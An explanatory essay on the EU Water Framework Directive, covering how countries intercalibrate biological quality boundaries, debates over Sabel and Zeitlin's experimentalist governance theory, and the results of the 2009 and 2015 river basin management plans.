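### Intercalibration

Each country designs its own methods for turning samples of algae, plants, invertebrates or fish into an ecological quality ratio. Unless these methods are compared, a government could class its rivers as good only because its method was lenient.

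Countries that share similar types of water, including Norway, compare their methods in "geographical intercalibration groups", one biological element and one type of water at a time. The Joint Research Centre's *Results of river fish IC-pilot exercise* describes an early exercise on river fish, in groups such as a Carpathian one with Romania, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The groups had only six months to exchange their data, score it with both their national methods and a set of common measures, and compare where each country drew its boundaries.

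The common measures are needed because the same ratio can represent different river conditions in two countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B both place the boundary between good and moderate at 0.60. Officials score the same set of sites with both national methods and with a common index. A site that scores 0.60 on A's method scores about 0.70 on the common index, but a site that scores 0.60 on B's method scores only about 0.50. B is therefore classifying rivers as good that A would classify as moderate. If the group agrees that good should start at 0.70 on the common index, B has to raise its boundary to the value on its own scale that corresponds to 0.70. Both countries can keep their own methods and their long records of past samples.

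Finally, after the committee of national representatives gives its opinion, the Commission adopts the boundaries in a decision addressed to the member states. Under Article 1 of the latest, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/721* (2024), member states "shall use" the values in its annex. In reaching this binding decision, the Commission relied on the network's non-binding guidance to judge which comparisons were complete.

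### Five countries and the animals on the river bed

One of the groups covers Alpine rivers. Its type R-A1 consists of small to medium rivers in the limestone country at the edge of the Alps, which drain between 10 and 1,000 square kilometres and flow over boulders and cobbles. Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia all have such rivers. For the invertebrates living on the river bed, the decision of 2024 sets these boundaries:

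| Country | High–good boundary | Good–moderate boundary | Class of a river with a ratio of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.80 | 0.60 | Good |
| France | 0.605 | 0.354 | High |
| Germany | 0.80 | 0.60 | Good |
| Italy | 0.97 | 0.73 | Moderate |
| Slovenia | 0.80 | 0.60 | Good |

A ratio of 0.65 is classed as high in France, good in three countries and moderate in Italy. The scales differ because each method scores the animals in a sample in its own way, so the same damage can lower one country's ratio much more than another's. A river exactly halfway through the good class would score about 0.48 in France, 0.70 in Austria and 0.85 in Italy. Intercalibration was meant to remove inconsistency between countries, and if it has worked, these three scores describe roughly the same condition.

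If the five governments had agreed that good status starts at a ratio of 0.60 everywhere, their standards would have been unequal. France would have had to fail rivers with ratios between 0.354 and 0.60 that count as good under the comparison, and Italy could have passed rivers between 0.60 and 0.73 that count as moderate.

The boundaries can also change with the type of river. In Alpine rivers that flow over granite and similar rock, the French boundary between good and moderate is 0.460 instead of 0.354, although the method has the same name. A ratio of 0.40 would be moderate in these Alpine rivers but good in French rivers where the boundary is 0.354, so officials have to assign a river to the right type before they can interpret its ratio.

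### How many methods, how long, and what is missing

The Alpine comparison was small. For lowland and mid-altitude rivers in the Central-Baltic group, the decision lists 18 sets of boundaries for invertebrates from 16 countries, because Belgium and Spain each have two. It also lists 16 methods for larger water plants. Germany alone has two for plants in small, sandy lowland streams, which put the boundary between good and moderate at 0.495 and 0.695. Rivers have other biological elements, and lakes and coastal waters need their own comparisons.

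The work took far longer than the first planning round allowed. The Commission adopted the first results in October 2008, little more than a year before the first river basin management plans were due. Those results covered only some of the biological elements. Many governments therefore classified at least some of their waters for those plans using boundaries that nobody had yet compared.

The Commission started a second phase to fill the gaps and adopted its results in 2013. Some comparisons were still only partly complete, and some country groups had no results for certain elements. The third decision followed in 2018, again with gaps, and the fourth in February 2024, more than 15 years after the first decision and nearly 23 years after the water directors set up the network. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of XXX* (2023), a draft sent to the Council in November 2023, contains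 the same account of these gaps.

The decision's annex has a separate part for methods that the countries could not fully compare, because they had no type of water in common, assessed different pressures or worked from different concepts. For example, if one country's fish method mainly detects the effects of dams and another's mainly detects pollution, a common scale would mean little. The Commission still made the boundaries for these methods binding, because it considered them consistent with the descriptions in Annex V. A binding boundary therefore doesn't always show that one country's "good" equals another's.

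The exercise also compares only biological methods, so countries' limits for phosphorus or oxygen can still differ. It sets only the top two class boundaries, between high and good and between good and moderate, and leaves the lower classes to national methods. Those two boundaries are enough to decide whether a lake's algae meet the directive's target. But under the one-out-all-out rule, a lake can still fail in one country because of a phosphorus level that a neighbouring country would accept.

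Even with these gaps, intercalibration is probably the network's clearest achievement. It required governments to open their standards to comparison and accept quality thresholds that some of their rivers would fail. A government can still improve its score by redrawing its water bodies, as the dispute over Poland's results showed, but it can no longer simply lower the threshold for a method that has been intercalibrated.

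### Does local experience reach the top?

The network was meant to learn from practice. Canelas de Castro (2010) discussed it in those terms in *From A Common Concept To Common Experimentation*, and later scholars emphasized the idea much more. There is some evidence that the network did learn this way. The Joint Research Centre and the Commission's environment department compiled the pilot basins' answers, and the water directors received the first results in June 2004, only about six months before governments had to finish their analyses.

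Ten years before the 2015 deadline, the network's own testers also warned it in writing about farm pollution, which would become the main obstacle to meeting that deadline. Galbiati and colleagues report that intensive farming was among the main pressures in practically every basin, and that all the participants saw an urgent need to link the directive to the Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm subsidies. Managers of Denmark's Odense basin had already concluded that they would need to cut nutrients from farms to reach good status by 2015. In Ireland's Shannon basin, farming took up 73% of the land.

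It is less clear how much the pilot tests influenced the water directors. The EWA slides list agriculture among the selected themes for 2005 and 2006, which is consistent with the directors having listened. But the 2001 strategy had already named farm policy as a priority before any basin had reported, so the tests may only have reinforced an existing concern. The directors could put agriculture on their agenda, but they did not run agriculture ministries or set farm subsidies.

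Local people also had few ways to reach the directors. Governments proposed the pilot basins, partly for their commitment and resources, so basins that lacked both were unlikely to be heard. Governments also nominated the experts in the working groups, and local managers generally depended on those experts to pass on complaints about the guidance. Nine basins had agreed to test the guidance on public participation, but only two had actively involved outside groups by the end of the first round. Most of the 15 pilot basins thought it was too early to do so. The directors therefore heard mainly from water managers and much less from the farmers, anglers and residents whose cooperation the plans would need.

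The EU Water Directors' *CIS Work Programme 2005 2006* calls the strategy "the adequate response" to the challenges of applying the directive, but this is weak evidence because the directors were judging their own project. Intercalibration offers better evidence that the network revises its work. The Commission reopened the comparison three times, and the network issued a second version of the instructions for the 2008 to 2011 round. Countries can also change their methods when monitoring turns up something new, and another guidance document explains how to fit a revised method into a finished comparison. The system passes on technical data from national specialists well. However, the pilot basins suggest that a problem outside the water directors' control, such as farm policy, can reach the top without anyone there being able to solve it.

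### New work since 2026

The EU has since given the network tasks tied more directly to legal duties. The Council of the European Union's *Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026), which explains the compromise behind the 2026 amendments, describes two of these tasks.

The first concerns watch lists, which name substances that governments must monitor for a limited period so the EU can learn whether they are a problem. Each list can include at most five substances or groups of substances for groundwater and ten for surface water. The European Chemicals Agency will write scientific reports to help the Commission choose the substances, and it must take recommendations from the Common Implementation Strategy into account, along with other scientific information. The network can therefore influence what every country must monitor, but the Commission makes the choice.

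The second task is to develop a method for identifying groundwater ecosystems, the communities of organisms that live in aquifers. The Commission is to do this with the member states through the network. Once a reliable method exists, governments must check for these ecosystems in groundwater that could support them. If they find any, they should set stricter standards to protect them, unless the standards that protect human health are already strict enough.

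The people who would probably do much of this work already have a full programme. The environmental coalition Living Rivers Europe acknowledged in its *LRE Letter to Water Directors meeting June 2026* (2026) that the groundwater working group had "capacity constraints", but still asked the directors to keep a planned task on making countries' assessments of groundwater more comparable. Intercalibration does not address this problem because it covers only surface waters. Delays in the network now also have legal consequences, because governments' duty to look for groundwater ecosystems does not begin until the network produces a reliable method for finding them.

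## 2002 to 2016: why scholars made it a model, and what critics answered

In 2002 the legal scholars Joanne Scott and David Trubek wrote about EU laws that set a goal and let governments choose how to reach it. In 2006 Scott and Jane Holder examined the Water Framework Directive and its Common Implementation Strategy as an example of this approach. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin drew heavily on that work in 2007, when they made the directive a leading example of their general theory, experimentalist governance. They thought the theory described how the EU makes rules in fields as different as electricity, drug safety and pensions.

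### Sabel and Zeitlin's theory

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) argue in *Learning from Difference* that the usual model of government, in which a legislature sets a goal, instructs officials and checks whether they obeyed, often fails because nobody knows the goal precisely enough to give clear instructions or recognise a good result. The EU's legislators were in roughly this position in 2000, when they required "good status" for waters but could not specify, for example, how many invertebrates a lake in that condition contains.

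Experimentalist governance is an arrangement for such cases, and it has four elements. EU institutions and member states jointly set broad goals and ways of measuring progress towards them. National ministries, regulators and other lower-level bodies pursue the goals as they see fit. In return, they must report regularly and take part in peer review, where they compare their results with those of others who tried different approaches. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures, and bring in newcomers whose views have proved indispensable. "Experimentalist" refers to philosophical pragmatism, which treats solutions as provisional and corrects them in use, and does not imply controlled trials.

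Suppose two governments have lakes full of algae. One pays farmers to leave unploughed strips beside streams, and the other limits how much manure they may spread. An inspector enforcing a fixed rule would check whether each had used the prescribed measure. Under Sabel and Zeitlin's arrangement, both governments report the condition of their lakes on a common scale and explain their choices to officials from countries that chose differently. If the strips work better, the second government has a reason to copy them, and the next version of the guidance can recommend them. If neither measure works, the participants may have to rethink the goal or the scale.

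Accountability also comes to mean that a government answers for the quality of its reasons to people who know enough to judge them. Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability. They build on Nicolaides and colleagues, who argued that only an official's peers have the knowledge to evaluate such explanations, but who also wanted the official to be open to challenge in court.

Sabel and Zeitlin give two conditions for this to be possible. The first is "strategic uncertainty", meaning that policymakers recognise that they do not know how to achieve their declared goals. The second is that no single actor can impose a solution without taking the others' views into account. Actors who are sure of the answer, or able to impose one, have little reason to learn from others.

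Both conditions held fairly well in 2001. Officials lacked most of the numbers they needed, and the Commission could not have written a separate method for every type of lake in every country. The conditions hold less clearly for farm pollution. In the invented lake from earlier, anyone can calculate that 500 farms must cut their phosphorus from 30 kg to 20. Real officials know less, as the competing estimates for Lough Neagh show, but part of the difficulty is deciding who pays for the reduction, and more knowledge does not settle that. The theory is probably most useful where officials lack knowledge, and less useful where they know roughly what to do and somebody powerful objects.

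In a later paper, *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (2011), Sabel and Zeitlin were more optimistic about where the approach could work. They argued that such regimes can adapt general goals to local conditions, learn from comparing different approaches, and correct the mistakes of one round in the next. They denied that success depends on a narrow set of favourable conditions. But they saw obstacles to starting such regimes across borders, since many participants with very different views may never agree on a first common goal, and one powerful player may block every proposal. They also noted that several of the international regimes they described were so new that it was unclear how well they would function.

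### How closely the water law fits

In a handbook chapter, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist Governance*, cite the directive and its implementation strategy as a good illustration of the design. Each of the four elements does have a counterpart in the water law, though none fits exactly:

| Element of the theory | Counterpart in the water law | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
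| Joint goals, with measures of progress | Good status, with class boundaries that countries compare | The goal is a binding duty with a date |
| Freedom over the means | Each state writes its own programme of measures | Other directives, such as the one on nitrate, prescribe some measures; exemptions give states some freedom over the goal as well |
| Reporting and peer review | States send plans to the Commission; countries compare their biological methods | The Commission assesses the plans; intercalibration compares how countries measure water, but not what they do to clean it |
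| Periodic revision | Six-year plans, "living" guidance, reopened intercalibration | The network cannot change Article 4 |

Sabel and Zeitlin call the idea of good status "explicitly open-ended", because officials develop the methods and values for assessing it as they go. This is true of the numbers, as the agreement on Alpine rivers showed. But the countries could not decide among themselves that moderate status is good enough for a farming region, because only the European Parliament and the Council can change the objective of good status. As a result, technical standards changed every few years, while the main objective hardly changed before 2026.

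Scott and Holder's reading, as Sabel and Zeitlin report it, partly closes this gap. Scott and Holder identified three routes by which the EU puts the directive into practice: further legislation, Commission decisions that a committee of national representatives reviews, and action by each state. These routes had become closely linked. For example, expert forums helped the Commission draft new water laws, and some then became working groups of the Common Implementation Strategy. The Commission and national representatives could also make guidance legally binding, as they did for national reporting. So the network could influence the law even though it had no formal power to change it.

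In *Emerging Experimentalism in EU Environmental Governance* (2010), Ingmar von Homeyer, a researcher at the Ecologic Institute, places the directive in a longer history of EU environmental law. In earlier decades, he writes, environmental laws often came from a coalition of a few pioneering governments, the Commission's environment department and the Parliament's environment committee, and each state then implemented them on its own. He argues that many important decisions have since moved to the implementation stage, where officials work in international networks and use indicators and reports to review policy. His two cases are the directive and the EU's Sustainable Development Strategy. The chapter appeared in a book that Sabel and Zeitlin edited, and it develops their theory rather than testing it independently.

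### The penalty default

Under voluntary cooperation, a government can send people to meetings, report flattering numbers and ignore the advice. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge this weakness. Their main answer is the penalty default, an outcome unattractive enough that the parties prefer cooperating to refusing.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea in contract law in 1989. Courts need default rules for questions that a contract leaves open, and the standard view was that they should choose the rule most parties would have agreed on. Ayres and Gertner pointed out that a less popular rule can work better if it makes people reveal what they know. As an invented example, suppose a factory orders a spare part. Most customers would lose €1,000 if the part arrived late, but this factory would lose €1 million because its only machine has stopped. The factory has no reason to mention this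 if the seller has to cover every loss, but if the seller has to cover only losses it could foresee, the factory will mention it before signing, and the two can agree on a price and delivery date that reflect the risk.

Sabel and Zeitlin extend this from single contracts to long-running regulation. An authority tells the parties to share reliable information and use it to regulate themselves, and threatens to impose a rule they all fear more than a compromise if they do not. Their main example is the Florence Forum, created in 1998, where regulators, ministries, electricity companies and consumer groups met twice a year to discuss the European electricity market. When talks stalled, the Commission threatened to use its competition law powers. Those powers work case by case and after the fact, so they could not have produced the detailed rules the market needed. According to Sabel and Zeitlin,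 the threat worked because everyone could see how badly using those powers would turn out.

This distinguishes their idea from an older one, bargaining "in the shadow of hierarchy", in which the parties bargain to improve on a nearly acceptable solution that the state could reach by itself. Each side can then calculate what it would gain by holding out. Holding out is much riskier if the fallback is both unworkable and unpredictable.

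Sabel and Zeitlin do not say what the penalty default is for water. Their other examples concern software, works councils and chemicals. The nearest candidate is a fine from the Court of Justice. But a government could cooperate fully in the network and still be sued over its lakes, so the threat is not closely tied to cooperation.

Article 4 looks more like the original idea from contract law. It sets a demanding default, good status by 2015, and lets a government extend the deadline if it discloses its reasons and plans. In principle, these disclosures should show why each water body falls short and what fixing it would cost.

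Requiring governments to justify exemptions can only work if somebody rejects bad justifications. Voulvoulis, Arpon and Giakoumis (2017), in *The EU Water Framework Directive*, report that governments used exemptions widely but justified them inadequately. Drawing on the Commission's assessments, they trace this partly to governments that had often estimated only how far existing measures would take them, not what else was needed. A government could thus avoid the default without supplying the information required for an exemption. Until the extensions ran out in 2027, a government that did little often got another six years, which a finance minister or a farm lobby would not fear.

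### The Dutch case and the missing politics

Jelle Behagel and Bas Arts, who studied how the Dutch government and its partners applied the directive, made a different criticism. In *Democratic governance and political rationalities in the implementation of the water framework* (2013), they argue that experimentalist governance shares a fault with other popular theories of EU decision-making. These theories have functionalist roots, meaning they tend to explain an institution by the problem it solves, and so they "undervalue political dynamics". A scholar who assumes that a network exists to solve problems may overlook people in it who are trying to protect a budget or shift a cost.

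Their alternative was to examine the different kinds of reasoning people brought to the work. Behagel (2012) distinguishes governmental, instrumental and deliberative reasoning in *The politics of democratic governance*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, and applies them to the setting of objectives, public participation, monitoring, and the role of regional and local authorities. The method was an interpretive case study of one country, based on interviews and close attention to the claims people made.

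One chapter of the thesis follows an argument over how ambitious Dutch water policy should be. After a report called *Aquarein*, it became common to say that the directive's objectives had to be "feasible and affordable", and others then built a counter-claim. What counts as feasible depends heavily on who has to pay. If the 500 farmers around the invented lake must bear the whole cost of coming down to 20 kg, the target may look impossible, but it may not if taxpayers share the cost. Experimentalists might see the Dutch position as a government simply using its local discretion, but a government that describes its choice as a technical finding about feasibility can avoid defending it as a decision about money.

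Voulvoulis and colleagues cite another of Behagel's findings. Meandering channels and soft banks can be important for Dutch water quality, but officials designed their measures to improve the separate elements in the directive's definition of quality, because those elements were how it was defined. This complicates Sabel and Zeitlin's theory in a different way. They treat common metrics as a way to see which approach works, but here the metrics also influenced which approaches officials considered, so comparing results would not necessarily reveal what officials had overlooked.

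A study of one country cannot show how often this happens elsewhere. It also does not show that Dutch waters would have improved faster with a franker debate, since voters might have chosen the cheaper targets anyway. But it does show that an account of the directive that covers only reporting and revision is incomplete.

### Agreement by lowest common denominator

Voulvoulis and colleagues report a related complaint, that the network's consensus rule left some guidance reflecting only "the lowest common denominator". It goes back largely to a 2004 report by the environmental organisations WWF and EEB, which both had an interest in stricter rules and were judging only the earliest guidance. But the complaint is plausible, given the effective veto that the directors themselves had acknowledged.

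A central claim of Sabel and Zeitlin's theory is that EU deliberation is driven at least as much by the "discussion and elaboration of difference" as by the search for consensus, and that participants treat any consensus as provisional. Intercalibration worked roughly like this, because it exposed differences and then reduced them. A vague sentence that 15 governments can all accept hides their differences, because each can read it as permission to carry on as before. The network seems to have handled differences well when it could express them as numbers on a scale, and less well when they concerned how much a government had to do.

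Countries also began with different levels of ambition. Bourblanc, Crabbé and colleagues (2013), in *The marathon of the hare and the tortoise*, suggest that some seemed to anticipate problems by starting pragmatically. Comparing the results of a cautious country and an ambitious one would show little about their methods unless the comparison allowed for their different targets.

Voulvoulis and colleagues accept that the directive introduced an experimentalist approach, but they think officials reverted to older habits in applying it. Under the directive, as they read it, officials should use the quality elements to detect pressures, work out what is damaging the whole catchment and then choose measures. Many officials instead tried to repair each failing element separately. They cite a Commission assessment that found no clear link between pressures and measures in 21 of 27 member states.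 In Germany, Kail and Wolter found measures against point-source pollution on many water bodies where nobody had listed it as a pressure.

This also makes it harder for governments to learn from each other, because they cannot tell much from a measure's success or failure if the government that adopted it did not record which problem it was supposed to solve. The paper reviews documents and earlier research, so its explanation, that officials never adopted systems thinking, is an interpretation. Lack of money or political support could produce the same weak plans.

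### Learning and results

The case for the directive as a model is that its process produces learning and that learning produces cleaner water, but evidence of learning does not establish that it makes water cleaner.

Officials from one country might learn through the network that unploughed strips beside streams remove more phosphorus for the money than advice visits to farms. Before a lake can benefit, they have to persuade their own ministry, the ministry has to find the money or pass a rule, and farmers have to plant the strips. Even then, the lake may take decades to respond if its bed is full of old phosphorus. Officials can therefore learn something useful without any noticeable improvement in the water. A river can also recover without anyone having learned anything, for example if an economic downturn closes a polluting factory.

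There is decent evidence of learning about measurement, above all from intercalibration, but much less of learning about what to do. Edward Challies, Jens Newig and two colleagues at Leuphana University in Lüneburg studied the part of the directive that requires authorities to involve the public. They define learning as updating beliefs in response to evidence, experience and new information, and they ask who learns, what they learn, and to what effect. Under this definition, a change in procedure counts as learning only if somebody's beliefs changed because of what had happened.

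Challies, Newig and colleagues (2017), in *Governance change and governance learning in Europe*, conclude that the extent of governance learning is "an empirical question". They argue that if systematic learning is not happening to any great extent, nobody can really speak of adaptive governance. They offer a framework for studying the question, including a typology of ways authorities could learn, but do not measure how much authorities did learn. They also call for more coordinated efforts to gather evidence, which suggests they did not think the existing arrangements were enough. Some authorities could build on earlier experience of public participation, while others were new to it and had to muddle through.

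The directive's six-year cycle gave authorities opportunities to learn. In 2017, more than 15 years after the network began and ten years after Sabel and Zeitlin described the directive as self-revising by design, researchers still had to ask whether anyone had used those opportunities. This is surprising, given how much attention the directive had received.

### What 89 studies covered

Blandine Boeuf and Oliver Fritsch, then both at the University of Leeds, reviewed the scholarship on the directive in *Studying the implementation of the Water Framework Directive in Europe* (2016). They searched three databases and the reference lists of relevant papers. One index listed 728 articles that mentioned the directive in the title or abstract. They kept 89 empirical social science articles on its implementation, all from English-language academic journals. They each coded every article separately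 on more than 35 points and settled their disagreements by discussion.

The coverage was very uneven. Scholars in the UK, Germany and the Netherlands led more than 61% of the studies, and their countries were also the most popular subjects:

| Country studied | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 24 |
| Germany | 19 |
| Netherlands | 16 |
| Spain | 11 |
| Sweden | 11 |

Most member states, including many that joined in 2004 or later, received little or no attention. Boeuf and Fritsch warn that this can distort judgements. A failing that looks serious in a British study might look minor compared with the record of a country nobody has studied.

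Some of the gaps matter directly for the theory. Of 33 studies of river basin districts, most of which cross borders, only one looked at both sides of a border, in a basin that Greece and Bulgaria share. Researchers had therefore hardly begun to study whether countries that share a river learned from each other. Boeuf and Fritsch count participation in the Common Implementation Strategy as one of six activities under the directive, but none of the 89 articles they list has the strategy as its key theme, while about half have public participation. The network that made the directive a model had thus attracted much less journal research than public participation.

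This is partly because they excluded books, book chapters and legal interpretation, so von Homeyer's chapter, for example, could not appear. But the review shows that the scholarly case for the network rested on a small body of work outside the main empirical literature.

Boeuf and Fritsch's review was not designed to show whether water improved. They excluded natural science and did not try to combine the findings of the studies they read. For an overall picture of implementation, they referred readers to the Commission's reports, among other sources. Fourteen of the 89 articles dealt with ecological status and goals, but an article on that theme may cover how officials set a target and not whether any river met it. An "overwhelming majority" of the studies were descriptive. One exception, by Drazkiewicz and colleagues, tested whether participation improves the ecological quality of decisions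 and their implementation, which is closer to testing whether water improved.

A real test would compare similar countries with and without the directive, but every member state had to apply it on the same timetable. Boeuf and Fritsch note, however, that states took part in the network to varying degrees, so a researcher could check whether active participants improved their plans, or their waters, more than passive ones. Even then, a difference might not be due to participation, since richer or keener governments probably took a more active part.

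Scholars of EU policy also have rival explanations for why some states do better. Some argue that states comply more easily when a law fits their existing institutions. Others point to the interests and beliefs of the people involved, or to national attitudes to obeying the law. Boeuf and Fritsch call the evidence for choosing between these explanations inconclusive. Any of them could explain a well-run river basin district without much help from peer review, so a convincing case for experimentalism would have to rule them out.

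### The defenders' reply

Sabel and Zeitlin had anticipated some of these objections. In 2007 they wrote that they were describing the institutions as their designers intended them to be. Ideally they would also have assessed how effective the institutions were, but they did not attempt this because the available evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment. Critics who fault the paper for not showing cleaner water are therefore asking for something it never offered. But Sabel and Zeitlin did not always keep to this caveat. The same paper begins by calling the EU's innovations "surprisingly effective", and the central claim of the book that followed (Sabel and Zeitlin 2010) is that the EU's "regulatory successes" rest on this process, which does require evidence of results.

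They can also answer anyone who finds the water law a loose match, because they define the four elements as functions that many different institutions can perform, alone or in combination. If governments do not formally review one another's plans, the Commission's comparisons and the working groups may together serve that function. This is reasonable, since institutions with different names often do similar work. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always find some body that reports, compares or revises. Fossum, who took part in a symposium on the 2010 book, called experimentalist governance a "useful heuristic device" for capturing how diverse political systems make policy, which is a more modest claim than saying it explains their success.

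Sabel and Zeitlin argue that public comparison can weaken established authority. When a ministry has to justify its choice beside those of other countries, opposition parties and campaigners can see that alternatives exist and use them. Sabel and Zeitlin call this "democratizing destabilization", but they do not promise that it will happen, because whether anyone takes the opportunity depends on domestic politics. In the handbook chapter, they also discuss how experimentalist reforms try to overcome disparities of power. Their disagreement with the Dutch criticism is about where politics enters the process. They expect domestic politics to decide how the information from the process is used, whereas in the Dutch case political reasoning had already shaped the objectives on which everything else depended.

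Their best evidence that reviews can change law comes from the EU's 1985 directive on environmental impact assessment. The directive gave little weight to alternatives to a proposed project, which the Commission's reviews identified as a major weakness. An amendment then required developers to describe the main alternatives they had studied and explain their choice. This changed the binding rules, which the water network could not do by itself. Scott and Holder saw some evidence that environmental impact assessments could turn decision-makers away from damaging projects, although other scholars ranked the directive among the worst implemented of the EU's environmental laws.

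The theory remained in dispute. In *Extending Experimentalist Governance*, a review of a later volume that Zeitlin edited, Rhodes refers to "much disagreement" over whether the approach is as pervasive as its authors claim. After the financial and eurozone crises, Zeitlin (2016) argued that EU governance in many key fields continued to take an experimentalist form, and that this form suited the Union's turbulent environment and divided power. Sabel later worked with David Victor on the harder problem of farm pollution in Ireland.

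## 2009 to 2018: the first plans and the missed deadline of 2015

People disputing the theory had no results to cite until governments published their river basin management plans, the first by December 2009 and the second by December 2015. The first plans showed that most governments did not expect to meet the 2015 deadline. According to the European Environment Agency's *European waters* (2012), 42% of surface water bodies had good or high ecological status in 2009, and governments expected 52% to have it in 2015, which meant they expected nearly half to miss the deadline.

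### What governments knew in 2009

The forecast covered 82,684 water bodies in 21 countries, so a rise of ten percentage points meant about 8,300 rivers, lakes and stretches of coast. It left out six of the 27 member states. Greece and Spain had no management plans to report, Denmark had not reported its exemptions, and Finland, Italy and Poland had too many waters of unknown status. The European Environment Agency later gave the two figures as 43% and 53%.

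The evidence behind the 42% was thin. Many countries were late in developing their methods and could use only a few biological elements. Officials classified many water bodies without monitoring their biology or chemistry, relying instead on expert judgement, based partly on the human pressures on those waters. The agency gave no starting figure for the chemical status of surface waters. Around 40% of them had unknown chemical status, and countries had assessed the rest in ways that were not comparable.

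The agency also projected river pollution by extending the measured trends from 1992 to 2010 in a straight line. On that basis, rivers below good status would reach the ammonium levels of good rivers around 2015 and the phosphorus levels around 2027, but nitrate was falling too slowly to reach the level of good rivers by 2027. The agency attributed the improvement in water quality mostly to better treatment of urban sewage, which a 1991 directive required. Some of the progress that governments could expect by 2015 would therefore have come without the Water Framework Directive.

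### What the second plans found

The European Environment Agency's *European waters* (2018) covers the second plans of 25 of the then 28 EU member states. Greece, Ireland and Lithuania had not reported in time.

| Share of waters | First plans (2009) | Forecast for 2015 | Second plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface waters, good ecological status | 42% | 52% | About 40% |
| Surface waters, unknown ecological status | 16% | No forecast | 4% |
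| Surface waters, good chemical status | No reliable figure | No forecast | 38% |
| Surface waters, unknown chemical status | 39% | No forecast | 16% |
| Groundwater, good quantity | 89% of water bodies | 96% of water bodies | 89% of the area |
| Groundwater, good chemical status | 83% of water bodies | 89% of water bodies | 74% of the area |

The last column generally describes the condition of waters up to 2012 or 2013, not in 2015. Governments had until December 2012 to get their first measures running, and fish and plants need further time to return after that. The 40% figure is therefore a poor test of whether the first measures worked, and it can't show exactly how far off the 52% forecast was. It does show that Europe was far from good status for all its waters as the deadline approached.

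Comparing 42% with 40% is also misleading, because officials had more monitoring sites and tested more elements the second time, and the number of intercalibrated biological methods had roughly tripled since 2008. Governments had high or medium confidence in the ecological status of fewer than a third of their surface waters in the first plans, and of 58% in the second.

Under the one-out-all-out rule, extra tests can lower a score without any change in the water. If officials rated the invented lake good in 2009 without data on fish, and a first netting in 2013 showed that the fish rated only moderate, the lake's overall rating would drop from good (green) to moderate (yellow).

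By the second plans, governments had also added, split, merged, removed or otherwise markedly changed about 10% of surface water bodies, so the agency compared only the 78,278 that had stayed more or less the same. Among these, the share in good or high ecological status fell slightly, even though about 16,000 moved up at least one class. This can happen if some waters rise from bad to poor while others drop below good. But governments attributed most of the changes to new methods, and many did not say whether a change was real, so the 16,000 reported improvements are weak evidence of recovery. Results for individual elements of ecological status look somewhat better. In rivers, the results for fish, invertebrates and the algae that grow on the bed all improved.

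In the table, the share of groundwater with good chemical status appears to fall from 83% to 74% because the agency switched from counting groundwater bodies to measuring their area for the second assessment. It found a small improvement by area. Counting bodies gave a lot of weight to Finland and Sweden, which divide their groundwater into units averaging 7 square kilometres, while the average elsewhere is nearly 700. The two countries had around half of all the groundwater bodies in the EU, most of them clean. Without them, the share with good chemical status in the first plans would have been 68%.

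Mercury had an even larger effect on the chemical results. In Austria, Belgium, Germany, Slovenia and Sweden, every monitoring sample exceeded the mercury limit, and officials concluded that all their surface waters failed. Across the reporting countries, 46% of surface waters failed the chemical test. Without mercury and a few other widespread pollutants that break down very slowly, only 3% failed. About 60% of the mercury that falls on Europe from the air comes from natural sources or past pollution, which a plan for a single river basin could do little about.

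### Missing the deadline by the rules

Governments gave exemptions to most of the waters they expected to miss the targets. In the first plans, about 72% of the surface waters below good ecological status had an exemption, as did 88% of those with poor chemical status. If the first share holds for all the water bodies in the forecast, about 34,500 were exempt from the ecological target. More than 95% of exemptions extended the deadline, on grounds of technical feasibility, cost or slow natural recovery. Very few governments used the other types, such as a permanently lower objective, which would have meant admitting that a water body might never reach good status.

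By the same rough arithmetic, about 6% of the waters in the forecast were neither exempt nor expected to reach good status by 2015. The status of some of these waters may have been unknown.

The agency found it "largely unclear" when waters with extended deadlines would reach their objectives, even though an extension requires a timetable. It also found that plans lacked precise information on how much the chosen measures would contribute. Voulvoulis and colleagues likewise found that governments justified their exemptions poorly. The agency also summarised a review in which the Commission judged many plans not very ambitious. Governments were relying on existing laws and voluntary schemes, which the agency warned could amount to "business as usual". So governments that missed the deadline used a procedure the law provides, but many of them probably did not meet its conditions.

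The Common Implementation Strategy responded to the missing information with revised reporting guidance in 2016. The guidance told governments to state for each water body whether they expected it to be in good status in 2015 and, if not, by when. They also had to name the human activity behind each exemption. This made it easier to see which governments were postponing the work and because of which activities, but it gave nobody a new power to refuse an extension.

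### Modest promises and ambitious ones

The Netherlands decided early to promise little. Erik Mostert, who had advised on the Dutch implementation, describes how this happened in *Law and politics in river basin management*, a 2020 preprint that had not been peer reviewed. He writes that in the first years of implementation, water quality experts and ecologists handled the directive as a technical matter, and many assumed that Dutch waters would meet the objectives without much trouble.

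The Ministry of Agriculture then commissioned the *Aquarein* study without the working group that coordinated the directive across ministries. In November 2003 the researchers concluded that good ecological status would require the country to take two-thirds of its farmland out of production. They had not considered longer deadlines, lower objectives or the softer target for heavily modified waters, so the figure was a very poor guide to what the directive would cost farmers. It was politically effective, though. Parliament took a water bill off its agenda, and one of the researchers later said that the study's purpose had been to force the directive into politics. In April 2004 the junior minister announced that the Netherlands would do nothing beyond what "Brussels" required and would not question existing land use.

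The first Dutch plans followed that line. Officials designated 711 of the 723 surface water bodies (98%) as artificial or heavily modified, compared with 17% across the EU in the second plans. A high figure is reasonable because much of the country is drained land behind dykes, but the designation also lowers the target. Officials also extended the deadline for 625 of the 723. The plans did include 2,540 kilometres of nature-friendly banks and changes to 628 weirs, pumps and similar works so that fish could pass. Water managers could do most of this themselves, and nobody had to consider changing how farmers used their land.

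Mostert contrasts the Dutch approach with that of Germany and France, where governments set ambitious objectives but left it unclear whether they would take the measures needed. It isn't obvious which approach is better for a lake, since a French lake with a high target and no funding may end up as green with algae as a Dutch one with a low target. A high target does give campaigners something to hold the government to, but the Dutch government at least meant to keep its promise.

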